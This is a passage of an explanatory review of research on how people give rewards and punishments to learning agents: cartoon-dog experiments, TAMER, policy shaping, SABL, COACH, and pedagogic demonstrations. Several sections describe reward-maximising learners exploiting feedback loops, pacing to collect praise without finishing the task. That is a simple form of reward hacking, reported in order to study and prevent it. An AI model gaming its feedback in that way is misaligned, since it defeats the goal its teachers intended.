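so V = 0.4 / 0.19, or about 2.1. That is more than twice the value of entering, so the dog never goes in.

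The pacing is a positive reward cycle, a loop of actions that returns to its starting state with a net gain in reward. Whether the loop is worth more than the task depends on how much the learner values later rewards:

| Discount rate | Value of pacing forever | Value of entering the house |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 24.6 | 1 |

If the scale stops at 1, the owner can't fix this by giving a larger reward for entering the house, but she can punish the backward step more heavily or reward the forward step less. At a discount rate of 0.9, any penalty above 0.71 for the backward step makes entering the better choice. Either way, she has to plan her feedback for all the steps together, because the right amount for each depends on the others.

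An action-signalling learner has no such difficulty with the original feedback. Ho and colleagues built one that starts with no opinion about which action is correct on each tile. It assumes that the teacher gives feedback f with a probability density of

1 / (1 + e^(−2f)) if the action was correct, and 1 / (1 + e^(2f)) if it was incorrect.

The two expressions equal 0.88 and 0.12 when f is 1. On the top middle tile, the dog can go left, right or down, so it starts with a one-third belief that right is correct. One full reward for going right raises this to 79%, and a second to 96%. If the owner does nothing, f is 0, both expressions equal one half, and the belief doesn't change. The praise for stepping forward after a retreat applies to a different tile, so it gives the dog no reason to retreat again.

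### Thirty-six people out of thirty-nine

Ho and colleagues built their dog experiments around these loops. If people were offering incentives, they should avoid positive reward cycles or remove them.

In Experiment 1a, 39 participants gave feedback on 24 separate moves, covering every possible step in the yard. A different dog made each move, so nobody was responding to a dog's history. Afterwards, participants answered questions about what a dog would find worthwhile. For example, 32 of the 39 thought a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by three praises than nothing.

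The researchers used these answers to avoid assuming that scolding exactly cancels praise. They counted a loop through the garden as positive only if the participant's own judgements implied that a dog would like the total. For pacing between two path tiles, they required positive feedback in both directions. By this test, 36 of the 39 participants knowingly produced at least one positive reward cycle. A six-step loop up the path, down through the garden and back to the start gave a total reward of +1.20 on average.

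"Knowingly" may overstate what the participants understood. They knew roughly how a dog would weigh a series of rewards and punishments, but nobody asked them whether a dog might walk in circles to collect the rewards. The result rules out the explanation that they thought the punishments outweighed the rewards, but it does not show that they noticed the loop.

The participants fell into two large groups and a few small ones. Fifteen people used feedback to show which actions were correct, rewarding steps towards the house and punishing steps away from it. Another 16 used it to show which places were allowed, rewarding the dog for stepping onto the path even when it was walking the wrong way. Eleven of these 16 mentioned the house when asked what they were teaching, so misunderstanding the task doesn't explain most of this behaviour. They may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path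 first, or they may have assumed that it could already recognise paths and gardens as kinds of places. In their earlier report on the same data, Ho and colleagues found only one participant whose feedback followed the pattern expected for a reward-maximising learner.

Using rewards to mark permitted places makes looping even more rewarding for such a learner. If stepping back earns 0.5 instead of losing 0.5, pacing beside the house is worth about 7.4. The same rewards could also confuse a learner that treats feedback as a signal about actions, because it can't tell which direction is correct when both earn equal praise. A designer therefore needs to know whether people are using rewards to communicate about actions or places.

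The feedback scale mixed biscuits and shocks, which sound like incentives, with praise and scolding, which sound like messages, and this mix might have influenced the results. Experiment 1b therefore split 80 new participants between two scales. Half used a scale that ran from a shock through a tap and a rub to a biscuit, and half used one with only degrees of scolding and praise. The labels made no detectable difference. A positive reward cycle appeared in the feedback of 36 of 40 people with the physical scale and 35 of 40 with the verbal one.

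### When the dog improves

Teachers might give generous rewards at first and then withdraw them, so that no reward loop remains by the end. Experiment 2 tested this with one dog that appeared to learn over several days. The researchers had scripted its progress, so it improved regardless of the feedback it received. Participants did not notice, and all rated the dog as at least somewhat responsive.

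In the shorter version, the dog walked perfectly for two days and then took the six-step loop. Participants still gave the loop +0.67 on average, and 24 of the 37 gave it a positive total. In the longer version, the dog walked perfectly for seven days first. Participants then gave the loop only +0.19 on average, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero, though they still clearly rewarded correct steps along the path.

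This result is less favourable to the communication account than Experiment 1's. A teacher would fade rewards to wean a learner off incentives, but so would a speaker who saw no need to keep telling the dog something it already knew. Ho and colleagues point out that a teacher trying to remove the loop could have done so quickly by making its total negative. However, the dog took the loop only once, near the end, because it was scripted to, so participants never had to deal with a dog that kept looping to collect rewards.

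### When the dog exploits the loop

In Experiment 3, the dogs actually learned from the participants' feedback, over ten days of up to ten steps each. Participants expected a bonus based on how well the dog would later do alone. Each taught one of six learners without being told how it worked. Two learners were action-signalling and four were reward-maximising. Of those four, two learned the value of each step by trial and error, and two could plan with a map of the yard. Ho and colleagues ran the experiment three times, with 180 participants each time. In one version the dog sometimes took a random step, and in another it never did. In the third, the pupil was a virtual four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom without stepping on a white carpet.

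People generally taught all six learners to stay on the path. They were much more successful at teaching the whole task to the action-signalling learners than to the reward-maximising learners, which tended to collect rewards along the path without going inside. Simulated teachers did eventually teach the whole task to all six, by rewarding only the final step and punishing walking backwards or entering the garden.

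The participants did not adjust their rewards when the dogs exploited them. Rewards for correct steps along the path fell slightly over the ten days, but no faster for the dogs that exploited them. In the version with random steps, dogs that could plan received slightly more reward than those that learned by trial and error. In the version without random steps, reward-maximising dogs received slightly more than action-signalling dogs for steps close to the house. Some participants may have tried other remedies, such as harsher punishments, but these weren't enough to break the loops.

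The learners that were better at maximising reward were mostly harder to teach. Those that planned with a map did worse overall than those that learned by trial and error, because they found the loop sooner. An engineer who builds a robot to maximise people's praise could therefore make it harder to teach by improving its algorithm.

Ho and colleagues conclude that people are strongly biased towards using feedback as communication. The same behaviour could come from people who meant to set incentives and did it badly. The researchers acknowledge that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create positive reward cycles by mistake. Ten short days may also be too few to discover the mistake. The feedback from the 15 people who marked correct actions supports the communication account, because it is almost exactly what someone labelling steps as right or wrong would give. Under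 either account, the designer should not treat the feedback as a quantity to maximise. A lesson in setting incentives is more likely to help if people are making a mistake than if they are in the habit of using feedback to communicate.

### Which learner people seem to have in mind

In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had people teach many kinds of learner and looked for the kind they taught best. This measures people's assumptions only if the learners are equally teachable, so the researchers first calculated how well an ideal teacher would do with each kind.

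Their dog moved along a row of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end. It started on the tile next to the door and returned there each time it went through. The teacher had to get it to prefer going right on every tile, including the three it would never reach by going right. The best strategy is to drive the dog away from the door first, by punishing steps to the right or rewarding steps to the left, and then teach it to go right once it has reached the far end. An ideal teacher needs about 11 steps on average. Chuang and colleagues proved that this number is the same for every Q-learner in the family they studied if the learners start with the same preferences, because each piece of feedback changes one action value and some reward will always move that value above or below the others.

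They then recruited 791 online workers and asked each to train three dogs, with at most 40 steps per dog. The workers could see the dog's current preferences. Half of them could also see, as they moved the feedback slider, how each possible response would change those preferences. The percentages show how many dogs people trained successfully:

| Learner | Without the preview | With the preview |
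|---|---|---|
| Q-learner, discount rate 0 | 47% | 51% |
| Q-learner, discount rate 0.1 | 47% | 47% |
| Q-learner, discount rate 0.45 | 35% | 37% |
| Q-learner, discount rate 0.9 | 25% | 22% |
| Action-signalling, adds up feedback | 33% | 30% |
| Action-signalling, averages feedback | 26% | 27% |

People did best with learners that ignored the future. Even then, they failed about half the time and took around 21 steps when they succeeded. The preview did not raise the success rate, though it slightly reduced the number of steps. Chuang and colleagues infer that people expect a learner to be predictable and to respond immediately to the latest feedback.

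The poor results for the action-signalling learners do not necessarily contradict Ho and colleagues, because the two tasks make different demands. In the nine-tile yard, the correct action on each tile never changes, whereas on the row of four tiles the teacher has to encourage a wrong action for a while and then discourage it. Suppose she has twice given a dog the full reward for stepping left from some tile. For the Q-learner with a discount rate of 0 and the study's learning rate of 0.9, the value of that step is 0.99, and a single full punishment lowers it to −0.80. A learner that adds up its feedback has a total of 2 and needs three full punishments before the total is negative, as does one that averages. These learners suit teachers who consistently mark the right action.

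The comparison between learners is also less fair than the proof suggests, because the proof allows rewards of any size but the participants' slider stopped at −1 and +1. This limit matters more when the discount rate is high. If the next tile has a value of 1, a punishment of 0.5 for stepping onto it still raises that step's value from 0 to 0.36, because the value expected from the next tile outweighs the punishment. Some of the failures with far-sighted dogs may therefore be due to the slider's limits as well as mistaken expectations. The researchers also excluded dogs that learned in fewer steps than the ideal average, about 9% of the total, because they attributed those successes to luck.

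People adjusted their teaching as they went along. When the researchers shuffled the order of each participant's feedback and gave it to simulated learners, none learned the task. Teachers can evidently respond to a pupil's changing behaviour, even though the teachers in Experiment 3 did not cut their rewards in response to exploitation. A discount rate of zero would also remove the loop, but the learner would then ignore all future rewards, so other algorithms avoid it differently.

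### From cartoon dogs to other pupils

The dog studies provide good evidence that when untrained adults teach a short sequence of steps using a slider or a few buttons, a far-sighted learner cannot safely treat their feedback as reward to maximise. However, the studies cover a narrow range of situations. The participants were online workers who knew the dogs were virtual and gave up nothing by handing out treats, and all the experiments by Ho and colleagues used the same nine-tile layout.

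Feedback was also the cartoon dogs' only incentive, whereas a real dog may be tired or want to get indoors. If each step in the pacing example also carried an effort penalty of 0.2, pacing forever would be worth only about 0.1, while entering would be worth 0.8, and even a reward-maximising dog would go in. Owners can therefore give feedback that contains loops for years without seeing a dog exploit them, which might explain why they don't guard against loops on a screen. For the same reason, we cannot infer from the experiments how often such loops cause trouble at home. Ho and colleagues leave open whether parents create loops that their children learn to exploit.

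Other research supports the idea that people treat rewards and punishments as messages, at least between adults. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which people who punished someone for wronging them were satisfied only if the offender showed that he understood why. In other studies, learners who believed that a teacher already knew their ability took praise as a bad sign and criticism as a good one, presumably because a teacher who praises an easy success must have expected little. Neither of Ho and colleagues' learner models reproduces this effect, because both treat praise as favourable whatever the teacher knows about the learner.

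## Algorithms that learn from rewards and punishments as people give them

Even when a learner isn't designed to maximize praise, its designer has to decide what a press of the praise button should change in it. Suppose the dog steps up from the start tile and its owner presses the button once. The TAMER algorithm uses the press as an example of how she responds to that step. Policy shaping treats it as evidence that the step is correct. SABL does too, but it also learns from the times when she doesn't press anything. COACH treats the press as a sign that the step was better than the dog's usual behaviour. These interpretations often agree early in training, but they differ when feedback arrives late, stops or changes as the learner improves.

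### TAMER: acting on predicted feedback

In TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, the learner predicts how the teacher will respond to each action and takes the action with the best prediction. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, describe its central assumption: each piece of feedback is an example of a fixed function that scores actions. If H(s, a) is the predicted feedback for action a in state s, and f is the feedback that has just arrived, the simplest version of the update is

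H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α × [f − H(s, a)]

With a learning rate α of 0.5, repeated full praise for stepping up raises the prediction for that action from 0 to 0.5, then to 0.75, and so on towards 1. This is the Q-learning update with a discount rate of zero, which ignores future rewards, so the dog that paced beside the house to collect more rewards would go straight in.

Ignoring the future works only if the teacher has already looked ahead. An owner praises the step up because it leads towards the house, so the dog doesn't have to work that out. If she responded only when it went through the door, a dog that learned as TAMER does would learn nothing about the earlier steps. TAMER's design fits the results of Chuang and colleagues, whose participants had the most success with short-sighted learners. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that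 Warnell and colleagues combined TAMER with neural networks in 2018, which let people train agents from raw pixels in short feedback sessions.

People usually react to an action after 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, according to MacGlashan and colleagues, who cite Knox's doctoral thesis. A robot that chooses an action every 33 milliseconds makes between 6 and 24 further choices in that time, so crediting the latest action would nearly always be wrong. TAMER divides the feedback among recent actions according to how likely each is to have prompted it. In the simplest case, every action between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds before the feedback gets an equal share. If the robot drove forward for the first half of that window and turned for the second half, each gets half the credit. Later feedback distinguishes the two actions, provided that the robot sometimes drives forward without turning.

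The right window depends on the interface. In *CHARM*, Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people in a university atrium to rate a simulated robot arm as it fitted a nut and prepared coffee. The robot paused every 30 actions, and a prompt offered five faces from "Very Dissatisfied" to "Very Satisfied". Responses clustered around one second after the prompt, so a window ending at 0.8 seconds would miss many of them. Choosing among five faces probably takes longer than pressing a single button, and the delay may also differ when the robot keeps moving. Designers should measure the delay on the actual controls before setting the window.

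Knox and Stone later tried a learner that used the predicted feedback to plan ahead. MacGlashan and colleagues note that this required a model of the environment and special treatment of the end of an episode (one complete attempt at the task). The ending causes trouble because, when feedback is mostly positive, a learner can collect more reward by never finishing. About 70% of the rewards in Thomaz and colleagues' kitchen game were positive. If 70% of an owner's responses are +1 and the rest are −1, a wandering dog receives 0.4 per step on average. At a discount rate of 0.9, wandering forever is worth 0.4 / (1 − 0.9) = 4, while entering the house earns 1 and ends the rewards. A general leaning towards praise is enough to cause this, even if the owner doesn't create a particular loop.

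A lower discount rate would help, as it does with loops. Another remedy is to return the dog to the start after it enters and have it count the rewards that follow as part of the same endless task. Entering is then worth at least 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so the dog no longer gains by staying outside.

TAMER also fails in a stranger way when teachers praise less over time. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure in a small wheeled robot meant to stay still whenever it saw a ball and drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. They first rewarded it with many rapid presses, which the software added up, for staying near the ball. They then taught it to drive forward when it saw the cylinder alone. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed, but it drove forward after the trainer rewarded it with a single press.

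For example, suppose the robot predicts feedback of 4 for staying and 3 for driving. If it stays and receives a single press, worth 1, then with α = 0.5 its prediction for staying falls to 2.5, below the prediction for driving. The praise counted against staying because it was smaller than predicted. Under this rule, an owner who praises a dog less as it improves would slowly unteach the step.

### Policy shaping: counting votes

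*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) treats feedback as direct labels on the policy. Its algorithm, Advise, resembles the action-signalling learner in the dog experiments, except that it uses only the sign of the feedback. It assumes that each response is right with a fixed probability C, the teacher's consistency, and that one mistake doesn't make another more likely.

If an action has p positive and n negative votes, the probability of that record is proportional to C^p × (1 − C)^n if the action is correct and to (1 − C)^p × C^n if it is wrong. When both possibilities start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

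P(correct) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ), where Δ = p − n

With a consistency of 0.8 and three more positive than negative votes, the belief is 0.512 / 0.520, or about 98%. Only the difference counts, so three votes to none and ten to seven give the same belief.

The learner can combine this belief with what it has learned by trial and error. Suppose its own experience implies a 30% chance that stepping up is the better of two actions, while the votes imply a 98% chance. Multiplying the two sets of probabilities and rescaling them gives about 96%. If the votes are few or evenly split, the learner relies mostly on its own experience. This makes policy shaping useful when the environment already supplies a reward and the teacher only needs to speed up learning.

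The weak point is the assumed value of C. If the teacher's true consistency is 0.6, the same three-vote lead supports a belief of only 77%. Fang and colleagues list the original work among studies that used programs as teachers, so a value for human teachers has to come from elsewhere. In their own study, they sorted each participant's ratings into negative, neutral or positive and compared them with a reward that an algorithm had calculated from expert demonstrations. The ratings fell in the matching category 52% of the time on average, and 74.5% of the time for the best participant. Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the calculated reward, and the neutral category makes agreement harder than in a simple vote, but assuming 0.8 without checking is still optimistic.

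Repeated mistakes do more harm than scattered ones. If an owner wrongly believes that a tile belongs to the garden, she will scold the dog every time it goes there. Advise treats ten scoldings as ten independent pieces of evidence and, with C = 0.8, puts the odds that going there is wrong at about a million to one. It also gives old and new feedback equal weight. If she praised a detour ten times because it was better than trampling the flowers, she must later scold it ten times just to bring the odds back to even.

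### SABL: learning from silence

Most of a learner's actions get no response. Advise ignores these actions, and TAMER may count an explicit zero as a poor score. SABL, an algorithm by Loftin and colleagues, uses silence as evidence. MacGlashan and colleagues write that SABL, like Advise, treats feedback as probabilistic evidence of the teacher's target policy, but adds parameters for how often the teacher gives explicit praise or blame.

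Suppose a teacher stays silent after 70% of correct actions and 20% of wrong ones, because she mostly speaks up to complain. Silence is then 3.5 times as likely after a correct action as after a wrong one (0.7 / 0.2). If the dog starts with a one-third belief that an action was right, one silence raises it to 64% and a second raises it to 86%. Now suppose the teacher mostly praises, and stays silent after 30% of correct actions and 80% of wrong ones. Silence is then about 2.7 times as likely after a wrong action as after a correct one, so one silence lowers the dog's belief from one third to 16%.

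The learner therefore has to work out whether its teacher mainly praises correct actions or mainly complains about wrong ones. It can start by assuming that she stays silent equally often after both, then adjust those rates by watching how she responds to actions whose correctness is already fairly clear. If it mistakes a teacher who praises for one who complains, it will take her silence as approval and grow confident in the actions she is declining to praise.

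Some of Hilpert and colleagues' participants planned to use silence deliberately, and Loftin and colleagues found that teachers differ in how much they rely on reward or punishment. But these findings don't justify treating every silence as a message. If the complaining teacher leaves the room while the dog repeats a mistake, five silent steps count in favour of the mistake by 3.5⁵, or about 525 to 1.

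This problem is worse when the learner makes decisions quickly. A robot that decides 30 times a second would accumulate 30 apparent approvals for each second its teacher silently watched. Learning from silence therefore suits tasks with slow, separate steps, where the learner can wait long enough to be sure that no response is coming and has some sign that the teacher is paying attention, for which a key held down while watching would be enough.

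### COACH: better or worse than usual

TAMER, Advise and SABL all assume that the right feedback for an action stays the same throughout training. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with another cartoon dog, whose owner wanted it to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing green ones. Participants first heard that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. They then watched it make two attempts that fit this description and gave feedback after each step on a scale from −50 to 50. In these attempts, the bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, the alright dog took a detour around them, and the good dog took the shortest permitted route. On the third attempt, every dog took the detour, whatever feedback it had received.

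If people judged actions by a fixed standard, the first step of that detour would have earned the same response from all three groups. It did not. COACH's explanation is that feedback expresses the action's *advantage*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the value of following the current policy from state s. Suppose that crossing the green tiles is worth 2, the detour 6 and the shortest route 8. The advantage of the detour is then 6 minus the value of the dog's current policy.

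| Dog's earlier behaviour | Advantage of the detour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing the green tiles | 4 | 9.8 | 24 |
| The same detour | 0 | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Shortest route | −2 | −10.8 | −18 |

The change of sign is good evidence that feedback depends on the learner's current behaviour. Tired teachers might press less, but tiredness wouldn't turn praise into blame. The evidence that feedback tracks the advantage in particular is weaker. A dog that repeats its usual detour has done neither better nor worse than usual, so its feedback should be about zero, but these participants clearly punished it. They had already corrected that dog twice and may have been annoyed that it took no notice. The responses to the improving dog also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 22. People seem to compare the learner with both its past behaviour and the goal, the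 two standards that appeared in the free-text answers in Hilpert and colleagues' study.

### From the advantage to an update rule

COACH changes the policy directly, without storing a prediction for each action. Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy π, and let ρ be the total discounted reward the policy can expect. A standard result, the policy gradient theorem, gives the change in θ that would raise ρ fastest:

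∇ρ = Σ_s d(s) × Σ_a ∇π(s, a) × Q(s, a)

Here d(s) measures how often the learner visits a state, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction to move θ to make the action more likely. The probabilities of all actions in a state add up to 1, so any changes in them add up to 0. Subtracting the same number V(s) from every Q(s, a) therefore leaves the sum unchanged, so the advantage can replace Q.

The learner can't add up every state and action, but it samples them by acting. It tries common actions more often than rare ones, so it has to divide by π(s, a) to stop the common ones from counting too much. If the teacher's feedback f equals the advantage on average, the update after each action is

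Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Suppose a dog chooses between stepping up and stepping right by softmax, and its preferences for the two are equal, so each has a probability of 50%. With α = 1, one full praise for stepping up raises its preference by 0.5 and lowers the other by 0.5, which makes stepping up 73% likely. A second makes it 82% likely. Even faint praise strengthens the action, and silence leaves the preferences unchanged. With this rule, the robot that drove away from the ball after a single press would have stayed.

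MacGlashan and colleagues show that the method reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, if feedback follows the advantage. The proof still holds if the teacher has a general bias towards praise. Adding 0.4 to every response in a given state has no effect on average, because the amount is the same for every action, just as V(s) is. In a single short session, however, it may have an effect. If the owner praises whatever the dog tries first, the dog becomes more likely to repeat that action and earn more praise for it, and may rarely try a better one.

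To give the exact advantage, a teacher would need to know the learner's current policy. In practice she estimates it from the learner's actions, so she will misjudge a learner that has just changed or that explores at random. For example, she may mistake a bad random action for a return to old behavior.

To allow for reaction time, the real-time version applies each of the trainer's responses to the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier. It also keeps an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of recent actions, so that one response can apply to several of them. The trace is multiplied by a factor λ after every step. At 33 milliseconds per step, an action's share halves in about 0.45 seconds when λ = 0.95, and in almost four minutes when λ = 0.9999. The wheeled robot's trainer had +1 and −1 buttons that used the short trace and a +4 button that used the long one. The +4 button could reward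 a whole sequence of actions, including any mistakes in it.

### How the methods compare

MacGlashan and colleagues ran three of the algorithms with simulated teachers in a 40-tile grid where the direct route crossed forbidden tiles. They repeated each combination of algorithm and teacher 99 times.

| What the simulated teacher gave | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for outcomes only | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor without a trace, reasonable with one |
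| Praise for each correct step | Fell into loops | Best | Nearly as good |
| The advantage | 14% of runs still failing after 100 attempts | 29% of runs never improved | Best |

Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for, so the result can't settle which one suits people. COACH is appealing because it was never far behind when its assumption about the feedback was wrong, at least once it had a trace. The TAMER column needs some caution because the update that the researchers print for it adds each response to a running total instead of moving a prediction towards it, so it doesn't reproduce the unlearning they saw on the robot. Huang, Aronson and Short also point out in *Modeling Variation in Human Feedback with User Inputs* that simulated teachers of this kind, unlike people, typically respond densely, without errors and without delay.

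On the robot, COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simple ones, such as following a ball, but needed reminders of earlier lessons. It failed to learn to travel back and forth between two objects. It also could not learn from a lure, where the trainer first teaches the robot to follow a ball and then uses the ball to lead it to a cylinder. The demonstration is impressive, but the comparison favoured COACH, because the only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how COACH worked and tapered praise in the way it is designed for. The robot also used a variant of the update that adjusts action preferences directly, so the convergence proof doesn't strictly cover it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended COACH to deep networks, keeping the premise that feedback estimates the advantage.

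### Teachers who want the same thing but score it differently

Individual teachers may use a feedback scale in their own ways, even if a designer interprets it correctly for the average teacher. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 36 people scored each of a robot's choices in the card game Set from 1 to 10. The player must find three cards that are either all alike or all different in each of four features, such as colour and shape. Each board of 12 cards had exactly one solution. The robot followed a script of 34 choices, most of them wrong.

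A wrong choice can be nearly right by including two of the three solution cards, or by satisfying three of the four feature rules with the wrong cards. A simple formula fitted to each participant's scores explained 84% of the variation on average. Nine people gave partial credit only for solution cards, seven only for satisfying the rules, and 20 for both. Almost everyone gave full marks for success, so they agreed on the goal but scored failures differently.

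This difference affects learning. Georgiou and colleagues used each person's formula to score new choices, then trained a separate model on each set of scores. Some sensible strategies produced significantly better models than others. Familiarity with machine learning didn't predict whose strategy would work well, so recruiting experts wouldn't solve the problem. However, the scores used for training were simulated, and the robot never learned during the sessions. People might have changed their scoring if they had seen its effects.

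A designer could try to model each teacher individually. Fang and colleagues asked their participants 28 questions about their personality, education, teaching habits and experience with robots. A neural network given only the calculated reward predicted 33% of the five-point ratings correctly, and adding the questionnaire answers raised this to 56%. Accuracy at predicting only whether a rating was positive or negative rose from 79% to 87%.

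These gains probably overstate what a questionnaire reveals about a new teacher. The researchers divided the 4,655 ratings at random, so nearly every participant had ratings in both the training and the test data. Twenty-eight answers are enough to identify almost anybody among 46 people, so the network could have learned each person's habits without learning how education or personality affects feedback. The direct correlations were modest. The strongest, between experience with robots and how well ratings matched the calculated reward, was 0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. The questionnaire didn't help predict delays. A fairer test would use only people whose ratings were not in the training data. In a product, a few minutes of calibration with the actual teacher may help more than a personality test.

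A teacher's habits can also change during a session. In *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024), Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues start from the observation that people adapt their teaching as a robot's performance changes. In *Leveraging Variation in Human Feedback Expression to Enable Natural Human Teaching for Robots* (2025), Huang aims to model such variation instead of removing it as noise. Hilpert and colleagues object that such models come from live sessions, in which people may already be compensating for the robot's faults. This objection is reasonable for a theory of teaching, but it matters less to a designer because the designer's robot will also have faults.

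*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) avoids modelling the scale by comparing people's real-time numerical scores only within short windows and keeping only their order. If an owner gives one stretch of walking 0.7 and another, a few seconds later, 0.3, the algorithm ranks the first higher. If the scores are almost equal, it discards the pair. The owner's scale may drift over half an hour without doing much harm, because the algorithm never compares the beginning with the end. The short windows should also help with the problem that COACH addresses, since the learner's policy has little time to change between the two behaviours.

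A further version trains a reward model for each user and takes a majority vote among them. In three test environments, learning from the converted feedback clearly beat learning from the raw numbers, and the voting version also beat rewards that experts had written by hand. Voting helps when people's disagreements are accidental. In the card game, a majority vote would impose one group's idea of partial credit on the rest, which is harmless if agents learn well from that idea.

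### Choosing a reading and checking it

TAMER suits quick physical behaviours, such as following a ball, when the teacher can judge each moment on its own and will stay until the robot has learned. Policy shaping suits tasks with a limited set of actions and a definite right answer, especially if the learner also has a reward of its own. SABL helps when steps are slow and the teacher is sure to be paying attention. COACH is the safest of the four for long training, where a clumsy attempt deserves praise early on and correction later. If many people teach the same learner, or one person uses a slider for a long time, converting the numerical feedback into short-range comparisons is worth trying first.

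Before building much, a designer can test whether a teacher's feedback depends on the learner's progress by having the learner repeat, late in training, a mediocre action that the teacher praised early on. If she praises it again, a fixed standard describes her feedback well enough, and TAMER or policy shaping is suitable. If she now scolds it, her feedback depends on the learner's progress, and a method that stores old praise will keep favoring actions she no longer approves of. The learner should also repeat an action it has mastered. COACH predicts little or no feedback in this case, so steady praise or growing irritation would be evidence against the advantage as a model of this teacher's feedback, even if COACH still learns from her.

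Other checks use ordinary session logs. TAMER's predictions should become more accurate as training goes on. If TAMER keeps predicting more praise than the teacher gives for actions it already performs correctly, the teacher is tapering off praise, and the learner may unlearn those actions. For policy shaping, the teacher should give the same sign of feedback to the same action in the same state about as often as C implies, with the exceptions scattered through the session. A run of praise followed by a run of blame means that the teacher's standard has changed. For SABL, the rate of silence after correct actions has to differ from the rate after wrong ones, even when the teacher is tired. If the two rates converge, silence no longer carries information and the learner should ignore it.

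## Learning from demonstrations that are meant to teach

With praise and blame, a teacher can only react to what the learner has already tried. She can also do the task herself while the learner watches and infers what she values. Engineers call this inference *inverse reinforcement learning*, because the program works backwards from behaviour to the reward function behind it.

The standard method assumes the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, meaning she takes better actions more often. For each reward function she might have, the learner calculates the probability of each step she took and multiplies these probabilities. It then shifts its belief towards the reward functions that make the whole demonstration likely. The calculation leaves out whether she knows anyone is watching.

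People may act differently when they know someone is learning from them. *Showing versus Doing* gives the example of a cook preparing chicken, who may make a point of washing her hands after touching the raw meat if a novice is watching, so that he sees it matters. A *literal* teacher simply does the task well, while a *pedagogic* teacher chooses actions that inform the learner. A learner is also called literal or pedagogic, depending on which kind of teacher it assumes it has.

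### Examples chosen to help

The mathematics of pedagogic teaching comes from research on simpler lessons, in which the teacher only picks examples of a concept. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe two linked problems. The teacher has to choose examples d that raise the learner's belief in the true hypothesis h. The learner has to infer h, knowing that the teacher chose d to help:

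P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

P(h) is the learner's belief before the lesson, and α sets how strongly the teacher prefers the most helpful examples. At α = 0 she chooses at random, and as α grows she comes closer to always choosing the best example. Each equation depends on the solution to the other, so the usual procedure is to start with a simple learner, work out how a teacher would teach it, then work out what a learner should infer from that teacher, and so on.

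Suppose the concept is either "even numbers" or "multiples of ten", both within the range from 1 to 100, and the learner starts out undecided. It sees the number 20. What it should now believe depends on where the 20 came from:

- If someone drew a number at random from the whole range and reported that it fits the concept, the learner gains nothing, because 20 fits both. Its belief in multiples of ten stays at 50%.
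- If someone drew at random from the numbers that fit, 20 had a 1 in 10 chance under "multiples of ten" and a 1 in 50 chance under "even numbers". The belief rises to 83%.
- If a teacher chose it, the learner can reason that someone teaching even numbers would have preferred an example such as 38. With α = 1, she would pick 20 only 0.4% of the time, so the belief rises to 96%.

Shafto and colleagues tested the model with "teaching games", in which participants who knew a concept chose examples and other participants had to infer the concept from them. The model fitted the results well for rules, concepts built around a typical case, and causal relationships. The learner's increase in confidence from 83% to 96% is justified only if the teacher chose carefully. If she wrote down the first even number that came to mind, the learner is more confident than it should be.

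### Taking a route and showing it

The same equations apply to demonstrations if the examples are walks and the hypotheses are reward functions. A pedagogic demonstrator then prefers walks from which a literal observer would infer the right reward function.

Even when a walk ends at its goal, the route can affect how much an observer learns about that goal. Take a yard three tiles wide and two high, with a house in each top corner and the walker starting at the bottom middle. She can reach the left-hand house in two steps by going left and then up, or up and then left. Suppose each step has a 90% chance of following a shortest route to the house she wants, and an observer starts out thinking the two houses equally likely. If she goes left and then up, he should be 98% sure she wanted the left-hand house. If she goes up and then left, he should be only 95% sure, because the step up was on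 the way to both houses, and she may have wanted the right-hand one and made a mistake on the second step.

In the first experiment in *Showing versus Doing*, 59 online workers moved around a small grid with three possible goals. All of them knew where the reward was. Half earned a bonus for reaching it (the doing group), and half earned one if a partner who saw their moves did well (the showing group). For the two goals where the model predicted a difference, the showing group took the more revealing route about 1.7 times as often as the doing group. The showing group also swerved more often on the way to the third goal, a difference the model had not predicted. The researchers suggest that these participants were trying to signal a direct line to the goal in a grid that didn't allow diagonal steps.

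In the second experiment, participants could teach something that would also be useful on other grids. A yellow tile earned 10 points and ended the round. White tiles were worth nothing. Orange, purple and blue tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which made eight possible reward functions. All participants knew which colours were safe. Those in the showing group also knew that an observer would watch them and then use what the observer had learned on a different grid, and that the observer's points would be added to the participant's own bonus.

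The 29 people who were only doing the task mostly took efficient routes. The 29 who were showing it went out of their way to step on several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and crossed back and forth over the border between two safe colours. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others. Someone who lost 2 points every time she stepped on orange or blue would be very unlikely to pace between them, though the pacing looks pointless to a literal observer.

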